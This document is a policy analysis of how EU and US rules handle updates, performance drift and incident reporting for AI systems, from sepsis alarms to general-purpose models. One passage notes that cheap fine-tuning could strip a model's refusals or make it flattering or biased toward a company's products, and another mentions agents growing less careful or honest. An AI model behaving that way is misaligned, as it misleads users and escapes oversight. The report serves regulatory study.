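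For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Device law still covers deaths and injuries, so most injuries from medical AI will fall outside Article 73. If a sepsis alarm misses a case and the patient dies, the provider follows the device rules, but Article 73 applies if the alarm discriminates unlawfully against some patients.

The EU AI Act required the Commission to publish guidance on incident reports by August 2025. The Commission announced a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) but does not appear to have published a final version. Separate rules cover incidents with general-purpose models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but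 that future incidents may not be.

### What the authorities can do

National market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's documentation, its logs, and the data it used for training and testing. They can also demand source code if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other methods. When an authority has good reason to think a system presents a risk, it must evaluate the system. If it finds a breach, it can order a correction, withdrawal or recall, generally in no more than 15 working days. If the company doesn't comply, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country.

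Article 82 is especially useful for adaptive systems because it covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. A provider might make only the changes it planned, pass all its own tests and still have an alarm that sounds too late for some patients. The authority can then order the provider to remove the risk without proving a substantial modification or any other breach.

To judge how far a system has changed, an authority would want to run the current version and the originally assessed version on the same cases. The Act doesn't clearly ensure that the authority can do this. Article 18 lists the documents a provider must keep for ten years, and old versions of the model are not on the list.

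The Commission's AI Office replaces the national authorities when one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, with exceptions including medical devices. It can order the company to keep data, give access to the system and explain it. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

### Reports and recalls in the United States

An American device maker must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. Doctors and patients can report problems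 but don't have to. The FDA makes the reports public in a database called MAUDE.

Recalls are usually voluntary, but the FDA can order one in serious cases. A maker that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must generally report this to the agency within ten working days.

These rules don't require most makers to measure how accurate a device remains in use. The FDA can order follow-up studies of some devices. A predetermined change control plan describes how the maker will watch for problems after an update, but few devices have one.

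In September 2025, the FDA requested public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. It asked about suitable measures, sources of data and the signs that should prompt a closer look. The comment period closed that December. The request created no duty to monitor, and it is unclear whether the agency will propose one.

### Few reports: safe devices or weak reporting?

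Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, only 36 (5.2%) had an adverse-event report on file in November 2024. The 489 reports on those 36 devices covered 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Makers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices a total of 113 times, including 85 recalls for software problems.

One explanation is that the devices are mostly safe. About three quarters of them are for radiology, where a doctor normally looks at the same image and can overrule the software. The devices also have lower rates of reports and recalls than other devices cleared through the 510(k) route, such as implants, which can injure a patient directly. The reports seem to pick up some real problems, since makers recalled 39% of the devices with a report and only 4% of those without one.

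The other explanation is that the reporting system misses most of the failures that matter for AI. Researchers have long known that MAUDE is incomplete. Of the reports on these devices, 94% concern malfunctions, which are easy to notice. Reasons for the recalls include a low battery, flipped images, and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. Only one of the examples given for the 40 recalled devices describes software with low sensitivity.

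A missed tumour doesn't look like a malfunction, because the software ran normally and the scan seemed clear. For a report to reach the FDA, someone has to learn months later that the patient had cancer, go back to the scan, and connect the miss with the software. Even then, a single miss is not evidence of a fault, because every such device misses some cases.

MAUDE also doesn't record how often people use each device, so a device that sits unused looks the same as one that works perfectly. Of the devices cleared since 2021, 2.0% had a report, compared with 7.1% of the older ones, but the newer devices had had less time to go wrong. Outsiders would often lack a baseline for checking whether a device's performance had declined, because only 24% of the FDA's public summaries gave a figure for sensitivity.

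Either explanation could account for the low number of reports. The kinds of problem reported favour the second, at least for accuracy, because the reporting system evidently picks up breakdowns but hardly ever a device that has become slightly worse at its job. That doesn't mean that many devices have become worse. Researchers could find out by taking a sample of devices with no reports and testing them on recent patients.

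### Why a decline is hard to see

Suppose a hospital uses a sepsis alarm on 1,000 patients a month, of whom 40 develop sepsis. At approval, the alarm caught 80% of cases, or 32 a month. After a change, it catches 70%, or 28. The hospital can't conclude much from one month with 28 catches, because an unchanged alarm would catch 28 or fewer about one month in eleven by chance.

The hospital needs more cases to be confident. The table shows roughly how many would give it an 80% chance of detecting a decline with a statistical test that has a 5% risk of a false alarm.

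| Decline in sensitivity | Sepsis cases needed | Time at this hospital |
|---|---|---|
| From 80% to 60% | 30 | 3 weeks |
| From 80% to 70% | 110 | 3 months |
| From 80% to 77% | 1,140 | More than 2 years |
| From 80% to 70%, only among dialysis patients (2 cases a month) | 110 | More than 4 years |

If the maker updates its alarm every year, this hospital could not detect a three-point loss before the next update. A hundred similar hospitals could gather 1,140 cases in about nine days by pooling their data. But pooling only works if they all run the same alarm, and the four health systems that tested the second Epic sepsis model had each tuned their own copy.

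**Late or missing outcomes.** The figures in the table apply only if the hospital knows straight away who had sepsis. If doctors have to review the records and this takes two months, the hospital needs about five months to detect the fall from 80% to 70%. By then, the alarm has missed about 20 more patients than it would have at its original accuracy. It may take years to learn whether cancer software was right. When a hiring tool rejects applicants, nobody ever finds out how well they would have done the job.

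**Rare harms.** Suppose the maker wants to show that the alarm contributes to a death in fewer than one patient in 10,000. Even if no such death occurs, the maker needs data on about 30,000 patients to be 95% confident. This hospital would take two and a half years to treat that many.

**Outcomes that the system changes.** A warning can prevent the outcome that would have shown it was correct. Suppose the alarm flags 32 of the 40 patients who are heading for sepsis, and early treatment prevents it in 12 of those 32. The records then show 28 patients with sepsis, 20 of whom the alarm flagged. Its measured sensitivity is 71%, although it really caught 80%, and the 12 warnings that led to successful treatment count as false alarms. If staff get better at treating patients early and prevent 20 cases, measured sensitivity drops to 60%, even though the alarm still flags 32 of the 40 patients.

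The error can also make the alarm look better than it is. If doctors mostly test for sepsis when the alarm sounds, they may never diagnose some of the cases it misses. Early treatment aside, if four of the eight missed cases are never diagnosed, the alarm will seem to have caught 32 of 36, or 89%.

These errors do more damage if the alarm learns from the same records. It would treat its warnings about the 12 patients it helped as mistakes and could stop warning about similar patients. Article 15(4) seems aimed at this kind of feedback loop, but it refers to "possibly biased outputs", and these warnings were correct.

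A hospital can get better data by having doctors review a random sample of patients, including ones the alarm didn't flag, without seeing what the alarm predicted. This is expensive, and it can't show which patients would have developed sepsis without treatment. Withholding the alarm from some patients at random would show this, but few hospitals would want to do that with an alarm they believe works. A cheaper option is to run the approved version silently alongside the new one and record where they disagree. This quickly shows how much has changed, but not which version is right.

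### When users can't tell what an update changed

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley coined the term *update opacity* for cases where expert users cannot say why an updated model gives a different answer to the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that the main danger is to users' habits. For example, a nurse learns over months that an alarm tends to overreact to patients who have just had surgery, so she discounts those warnings a little. If an update fixes the fault and nobody tells her, she will keep discounting warnings that are now reliable, and care may get worse even though the alarm has improved.

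Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways this can happen. The provider may never have recorded what changed. It may have recorded the change where users can't find it in time, such as deep in the technical documentation. Or users may have the information but be unable to apply it, like a doctor who is handed a page of statistics in an emergency.

Sometimes even the hospital's managers don't know a system has been updated. Khan and Saeed point out that the supplier of an underlying general-purpose model can retrain it and change the system's clinical behaviour without the hospital doing anything.

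The AI Act requires the instructions for use to describe the changes that the provider planned at the first assessment, so a hospital knows roughly what to expect. But the hospital cannot learn from them what a particular update did. Ferrario and Hatherley consider the Act's test for changes too coarse for this problem, because many updates that need no new assessment still affect how much users should rely on the system.

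They discuss two remedies that Hatherley had proposed earlier. With *dynamic model reporting*, the provider keeps revising its documentation as the model changes, instead of writing it once. With *update compatibility*, the provider limits how far an update may depart from behaviour that users have come to rely on. For example, suppose the old version is right in 80 of 100 test cases and two candidate updates are each right in 85:

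| | Old errors fixed | New errors introduced | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | 12 | 7 | 85 |
| Update B | 6 | 1 | 85 |

Updates A and B have the same accuracy, but A fails in seven cases where users had good reason to trust the alarm. A provider that cares about compatibility would choose B. The choice is harder if A is right in 90 cases, because the provider then has to decide how much accuracy to give up to avoid surprising people.

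Ferrario and Hatherley propose disclosure based on thresholds, in which the provider tells each group about the changes that matter to its work. A nurse might hear only that warnings after surgery are now more reliable, while the hospital's safety team gets the full figures. Telling users about every change would overload them, and stopping updates would leave the system out of date.

This is sensible, but the result depends heavily on who sets the thresholds and what they compare. If the provider compares each version only with the one before, small changes can add up, as in bio-creep, without ever triggering a notice. Comparing each version with the one users were last notified about would be safer.

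### Acting on harm or acting on change

Harm triggers the duty to report an incident whether or not the system's behavior has changed, so nobody has to define or measure a change. But the report comes after the injury, and only if somebody connects the injury with the system.

The test for a substantial modification is based on change, so it can apply before anyone gets hurt. Some changes can also be detected without knowing the true outcomes. When COVID-19 arrived, the share of patients setting off the first Epic alarm rose from 9% to 21% in six weeks, and a hospital could have seen this increase in its own logs. But many of the extra alerts may have been correct, so a hospital that investigates every such change will often find nothing wrong. If it investigates only larger changes to avoid this, it will miss small ones.

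An agent that becomes slightly less careful each week may never cause a reportable incident or undergo a change that anyone thinks worth assessing. The provider could still catch the decline through its monitoring plan under Article 72. For example, it could run the current agent and the assessed version on a fixed set of tasks each month, and investigate whenever they disagree on more than 5%. The Act doesn't require such a limit. The Commission could recommend one in its 2027 guidance, but providers would be free to ignore it.

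## What rules apply when a general-purpose model is updated?

Neither the EU nor California requires a regulator to approve an update to a general-purpose model. In the EU, an updated model counts as the same model as long as its original provider makes the changes. The provider has to keep the model's documentation current and, for the most advanced models, reassess the risks when a change is significant. California requires a new public report for a "substantially modified" frontier model, but the developer decides which updates qualify.

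### No assessed purpose to compare with

The AI Act's test for a substantial modification compares an update with the purpose or expected performance covered by the system's conformity assessment. A general-purpose chatbot has normally had no such assessment, so there is nothing to compare the update with. CERRE concludes that the test can't work in the same way for these systems.

One of its examples is a university where teachers use a chatbot to write exam questions and sample solutions, then mark students' answers by hand against those solutions. Education is one of the Act's high-risk areas, but it is unclear whether this use is close enough to marking to count as high-risk. If the supplier updates the model and the sample solutions get slightly worse, some students will lose marks, and nobody will be able to point to an approved version that produced better solutions.

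The Act deals with this partly by regulating the model separately from the product. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's model, both are regulated objects, and each provider has its own duties. The model falls under Chapter V of the Act, which requires no conformity assessment and has no test for substantial modification.

Under Chapter V, providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single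 steps of arithmetic.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

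### The same model for life

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will apply Chapter V. They don't bind providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

In the Commission's view, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the first stage of training, which gives it its general abilities. Anything the provider does to the model after that, before or after release, is part of the same model's life. If a provider released a model, retrained it five times to behave differently and sold every version, the six versions would legally be one model. The draft had allowed a provider's own changes to create a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), but the final text does not.

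The advantage over the high-risk rules is that a provider can't avoid its duties by arguing that an update was too small to make a new model, because the duties never stopped. It must keep its documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, assess that risk continuously. The disadvantage is that even a big update doesn't automatically trigger a check. Two versions that behave very differently can legally count as the same model, so that legal status is little evidence that old test results still hold.

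The definition also benefits providers of older models. They have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies this deadline to those models "throughout their entire lifecycle". On that reading, a provider that released a model in July 2025 could retrain it heavily in 2026 and keep the 2027 deadline, while a competitor that released a new model in 2026 would have to comply at once.

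An update can still move a model into the systemic-risk class, because the computing power used to train it is added to the earlier total. For example, if a provider uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train a model and later uses another 2.5 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the total rises from below the threshold to 1.05 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

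The Commission has fairly detailed rules on what computing power a provider counts. If the provider generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it counts the computing power used for all 100. It doesn't count the power used for testing, or for training a larger model from which it distils a smaller one. A small model can therefore acquire many of a larger model's abilities without most of the larger model's computing power counting towards its total.

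### When a company that fine-tunes becomes the provider

Different rules apply when another company changes the model. The AI Act's preamble accepts that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when. The European Commission treats the company as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

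The one-third test still seems to apply. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), lists 18 July 2025 as the publication date and showed no newer version in May 2026. Mayer Brown describes guidelines on general-purpose models issued in April and July 2026, which would suggest a revision, but its July date is also the 18th, so it may have the wrong year.

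For many large language models, the Commission estimates training compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. If a company fine-tunes the whole model, P is the same before and after, so it cancels out and the test becomes whether the company trained the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

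Take a model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Modification | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 short examples | 3 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00002% |
| Further training on a large company archive | 10 billion | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.07% |
| The one-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 33.3% |

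The computation in the first row would take a single H100 chip about 40 minutes, at the speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in one of its examples. The same chip would need about 135 years to reach the threshold.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet its criterion today, and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. It made the threshold relative so that companies modifying small models wouldn't be at a disadvantage. It also wanted a test that is easy to apply. That is reasonable, because a small firm can count tokens much more easily than it can measure a change in systemic risk.

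But compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. In published experiments, fine-tuning on a few thousand examples has changed a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the examples. With less than a millionth of the threshold compute, a company could train the 70-billion-parameter model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

The Commission could still call that company a provider, because the threshold is only an indicator and the test is whether the model has changed significantly. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) likewise describes the assessment as case by case. Removing a model's refusals might well count as a significant change in systemic risk. It would be much harder to argue that a model had changed significantly if it had become more flattering or started favouring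 one company's products, because its generality and capabilities would be the same.

Oddly, a customer can also become a provider after much less training if the original developer keeps its compute figures secret. A company that can't find out or estimate the original compute has to use a fallback threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and otherwise a third of 10²³, the level at which the Commission generally considers a model general-purpose. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the fallback lowers the threshold from 5 trillion tokens to about 79 billion, which is 63 times less training.

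A company that becomes the provider has to document only its own modification and the data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model and has to notify the Commission.

The original provider seems to keep some responsibility for modifications below the threshold. The Commission justifies the one-third test partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The provider may even count as the modifier when customers fine-tune a model on its servers, because the Commission considers control of the model's weights (its parameters) an important factor in deciding who made a change. This doesn't help with a model that anyone can download, because the provider can't see what people do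 to their copies.

### What the Code of Practice requires after an update

For models with systemic risk, the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers that sign it can show that they meet the Act's safety duties. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers that don't sign instead report to the AI Office on how they intend to comply.

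A signatory to the Code runs light tests, which can be automated, at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. It chooses these points itself and justifies them in its safety framework. They can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, how much computing power the model uses to answer, or what tools the model can use. The Code sets no minimum frequency.

After release, the signatory must also monitor the model's capabilities, its "propensities" (how it tends to behave) and its effects. A signatory whose own products run on the model must monitor the model inside those products.

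The signatory must complete a full risk assessment before the model first goes on the market. It sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, it must repeat the assessment and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities through further training, access to new tools, a change in how people use the model, and a serious incident. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

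The signatory also has to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is due for release in less than a month.

The signatory writes part of this test itself, because its report has to list the foreseeable conditions under which its explanation would fail. For example, if a provider argues that its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack because it has no way to run code, giving the model a tool that runs code would defeat that argument, and the provider would have to reassess the risk. A provider that gives vague reasons will have fewer conditions that trigger a reassessment, though the AI Office can ask questions about a vague report.

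On paper, this approach handles small changes better than a rule that compares each version with the one before. The provider has to check whether its last explanation still holds for the current model, so it considers the combined effect of ten minor updates. It must also define risk levels by what a model can do, and those levels stay the same when the model is updated. The weakness is that the provider decides whether a change is "material". If it wrongly decides that a change is not, the next fixed check could be six months away.

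The Model Report also has to describe how the provider expects to develop the model over the next six months, including how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities. This is somewhat like the FDA's predetermined change control plans, but the provider doesn't have to set a pass mark for each planned change, and the description doesn't exempt the provider from any obligations. The AI Office gets advance notice and can compare the forecast with what the provider later releases.

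That comparison requires old records. Under the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), signatories update their documentation for new versions of a model and keep the previous documentation. This preserves a description of the old model, but a description is less useful than a working copy.

It can also be unclear whether an A/B test, or a trial on a public comparison site such as LMArena, puts an update on the market. CERRE notes that general-purpose models apparently have no equivalent of the Act's rules for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions. If such a trial counts as making the change available, the provider must finish any new risk assessment before the trial that was supposed to inform it. If it doesn't, thousands of people might use a version the provider has not fully assessed.

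### California, New York and Colorado

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing power itself, so a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model isn't one.

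A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The basic report is short and includes the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk roughly means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

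The statute leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer must then follow its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

This approach is defensible because the technology changes quickly and a fixed number could soon be out of date. It also gives the attorney general a definite standard to enforce, provided the developer has written one. But a developer that sets a high threshold for what counts as substantial will have to publish fewer reports, and the law sets no minimum. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework at all, so outsiders may not know what threshold they use.

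New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same rule. It requires a report for a new or substantially modified frontier model and relies on developers to explain in their frameworks what "substantially modified" means. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and in March 2026 she signed the amendments, which brought it close to California's text. New York has a stricter deadline for safety incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

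Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which covered AI used in important decisions such as hiring and lending, did define "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that creates a new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Companies using such a system would have had to complete a new impact assessment within 90 days of the change. Like the EU, Colorado exempted changes that resulted from continued learning if the first assessment had determined them in advance.

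That rule never took effect. The legislature delayed the act until June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that drops the impact assessments and starts in January 2027. Colorado's definition had an advantage over California's because it depended on a new risk and the developer couldn't choose its own threshold. But it would have missed most changes to a general-purpose model, because it covered only deliberate changes that created a new risk of discrimination.

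### How developers decide when to test again

California and New York leave the decision to developers, and the EU's Code lets developers choose their own trigger points, so the companies' safety frameworks matter a great deal. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety work fits the Code. Companies revise these frameworks often, and the versions below are from 2025 and early 2026.

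| Developer and version | What led to a new risk assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | A fourfold increase in "effective compute", or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, since the last full tests |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The first outside release of a new frontier model; later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
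| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model; an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability; a significant change in how people can use a model, such as allowing fine-tuning |

("Effective compute" is training compute adjusted for better training methods, which get more ability out of the same amount of arithmetic.)

Anthropic's 2025 version is the easiest for an outsider to check because it includes numbers. The six-month limit is particularly useful for gradual change. It runs from the last full tests, so a series of small updates can't postpone the next full tests indefinitely. Regular reports have the same advantage.

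Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's triggers require more judgement. They are also partly circular, because the developer has to know that an update made the model more capable before it knows that the update needs a full assessment. Quick tests on every version can solve much of this problem, but only for the abilities they measure.

OpenAI's trigger for changes in use is the broadest of these in one respect, because it can apply when the model hasn't changed. The triggers that depend on a change in the model mostly apply when its capabilities increase. That makes sense if the main worry is that a model will learn to help someone build a weapon. But a model that became less careful or less honest without becoming more capable usually wouldn't be reviewed until the next scheduled date.

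### Which changes start which duty

The table summarizes these rules. The second column is for a model with systemic risk whose provider has signed the Code, and the last column also covers New York from January 2027.

| Change | EU: the model's own provider | EU: another company | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pre-training run | New model, so a full assessment and Model Report before release | It is the provider of its own model | New report if the model is over 10²⁶ operations |
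| Fine-tuning | Same model; full assessment first if the change is material | Becomes a provider if it changes the model significantly, with one third of the original compute as the indicator | New report if the developer's framework counts it as substantial |
| New system prompt | Reassessment only if the change undermines the case for safety | No duty under the model rules | Depends on the framework |
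| Added tools | Reassessment if material; the Code gives tools as an example | No duty under the model rules | Depends on the framework |
| Stored memory | Monitoring in the provider's own products; reassessment if behaviour changes materially | No duty under the model rules | Doubtful, since the model is unchanged |

A company in the third column may still become the provider of a high-risk *system* under Article 25.

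System prompts are a borderline case. The Code requires the Model Report to include the prompt, so the AI Office can see what it was at the time of filing. But a new prompt doesn't by itself require an updated report. A provider could reasonably conclude that a rewrite left the risk of a catastrophe unchanged, even if it changed the replies every user got. And if someone edits the prompt without proper approval, as happened with Grok in 2025, nobody will have assessed the risk first.

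Stored memory fits these rules least well because it can change how a product behaves without a new release to prompt an assessment. A provider that tests its model with an empty memory will get the same results each time, even if the product now behaves differently for someone who has used it for a year. Monitoring under the Code could reveal this in the provider's own chatbot, if the provider looks at long-term users separately. When another company adds the memory to its own product, the model's provider may never see the change, and that company has no duty to look for it unless its product is high-risk.

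## How might the FDA treat devices built on general-purpose models?

The FDA has not decided how to treat devices built on general-purpose models. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. Many of these devices run on another company's general-purpose model. The FDA is considering testing the devices somewhat as doctors are tested, and accepting less evidence before sale if makers monitor them more closely afterwards. It also asks what a maker should do when its supplier changes the model.

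The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled devices is a consultation and changes no rules. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers, according to the paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Many companies had expected draft guidance, according to the law firm Covington's briefing, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Formal policy could take months or years. The FDA issued its final guidance on change control plans more than five years after its 2019 discussion paper on adaptive algorithms.

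It is unclear whether any such device is on the market. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive after the paper came out that the agency had not yet authorised one. But *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get clearance, reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc, a device with a language model, in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, so the FDA may not count it as generative AI.

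### Two scales of risk

The FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence:

- information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of future heart trouble;
- information that directs an action, such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care;
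- action under a health professional's supervision;
- fully autonomous action.

The other scale runs from limited to severe consequences. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low and advice on adjusting insulin ranks high. Software that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than software that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

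A chatbot that asks patients recovering from surgery at home about fever and other signs of sepsis, then tells them whether to seek care, would rank fairly high on both scales. Adding "talk to your doctor" might not lower its rank, because the FDA would look at what the advice does in practice. A conversation can also start with general information and end with an instruction, so the agency is considering whether to assess whole conversations. It would count both missed warning signs and unnecessary referrals as errors, since sending patients to hospital needlessly can also harm them.

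Covington points out that the FDA doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device risk classes. In its comment, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, supports the two scales but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It worries that makers will design their products around the boundary if a small difference in rank brings a much heavier burden. It also argues that a tool isn't riskier just because patients use it, and that the FDA should consider what safeguards apply before the output affects a medical decision.

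### An exam for devices

Regulators usually test software on a representative sample of inputs. As Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports, the FDA thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for that here. Medical schools have the same problem with doctors, whom they can't test on every patient they might meet. The FDA therefore suggests a "competency-based" approach, which begins with benchmarking, a large set of tests outside clinical use. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups:

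| Group | What the tests would cover |
|---|---|
| Safety (three elements) | Recognising emergencies; staying within the device's scope, even when a user tries to manipulate it; admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency (four) | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculations such as doses; clear communication |
| Generalisability (two) | Consistent answers when a question is reworded; performance across groups of patients |
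| Agentic ability (one) | Planning safely; noticing when a tool fails; waiting for human approval before irreversible actions |

The maker would use the elements that suit its device and set the pass marks in advance. It would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. The least demanding way to do this is to run the device on past patients' data. In a "shadow deployment", the device runs in a working hospital but staff don't see its answers. Other methods include tests with trained actors, clinicians' reviews of real cases and, for some devices, a prospective clinical study.

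The FDA would test the finished device, not the underlying model alone, which makes sense because prompts and safety filters also shape the advice.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers the two stages to be essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. Her more basic criticism is that pass marks should come from a device's design requirements, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write those for software whose outputs vary. The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability, and would prefer tests of specific tasks. The Chamber and the FDA may be close in practice, since the FDA also wants to choose tests by intended use.

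The comparison with doctors is weakest on updates, because a supplier can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, whereas a doctor is still the same person after she passes her exams.

### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks at authorisation in exchange for stronger monitoring. Crowell lists three possible kinds of monitoring: rerunning the benchmarks and comparing the results with set thresholds, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for declines in performance caused by changes in patients, data or the model.

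Innolitics strongly favours accepting less study before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale measures one version on one group of patients, when the device maker has no revenue, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells the engineering work involved, so it has an interest, but its point about versions is a good one. However, patients bear the extra risk while the evidence comes in, which can take years if the decline in performance is small.

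Repeating the benchmarks is much faster because the maker already knows the right answers. But it can't reveal a problem with patients unlike those in the benchmarks. Fixed thresholds would also let a device that started well above them get worse and still pass, unless the maker compared each version with the best one so far.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will make the trade. Its guidance already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on this.

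### When the supplier changes the model

The FDA's ordinary rules assume that the maker decides when to change its device. With a rented model, the supplier may decide. For the sepsis chatbot, the problem could develop like this:

1. The maker builds the chatbot on a supplier's model, tests it and gets FDA clearance. The maker is responsible for the device, including the parts it didn't build.
2. The supplier improves the model for its customers in general, few of whom make medical devices. The new version might, for example, be more reassuring in conversation, which many users like but which is dangerous in a patient with early sepsis.
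3. Unless the maker uses a dated version, the chatbot changes that day, perhaps without notice. A dated version only delays the change until the supplier retires it.
4. The maker has to judge whether the change could significantly affect safety and so needs a new submission. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, notes that makers often have limited information about such a model's architecture, training methods and data. The maker can test the new version's answers but can't look up what the supplier changed.
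5. If the change needs a new submission, the maker may run out of time. A typical 510(k) review takes about five months, so a maker that had 90 days' notice and filed on the first day would still face a gap of two months, in which it would have to switch the chatbot off or run a version the FDA hadn't cleared.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes three sources of change in these devices: the maker's own updates, ongoing evolution of the model, and updates by an outside developer. The FDA is considering responses that range from a note in the maker's internal records to authorisation before the change. It asks for views on which changes should get which response, and on how makers should detect a supplier's update.

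According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA suggests predetermined change control plans but acknowledges that device makers may struggle to specify changes in advance. The current guidance on these plans is poorly suited to updates by a model's supplier, because the device maker is supposed to describe details that only the supplier knows.

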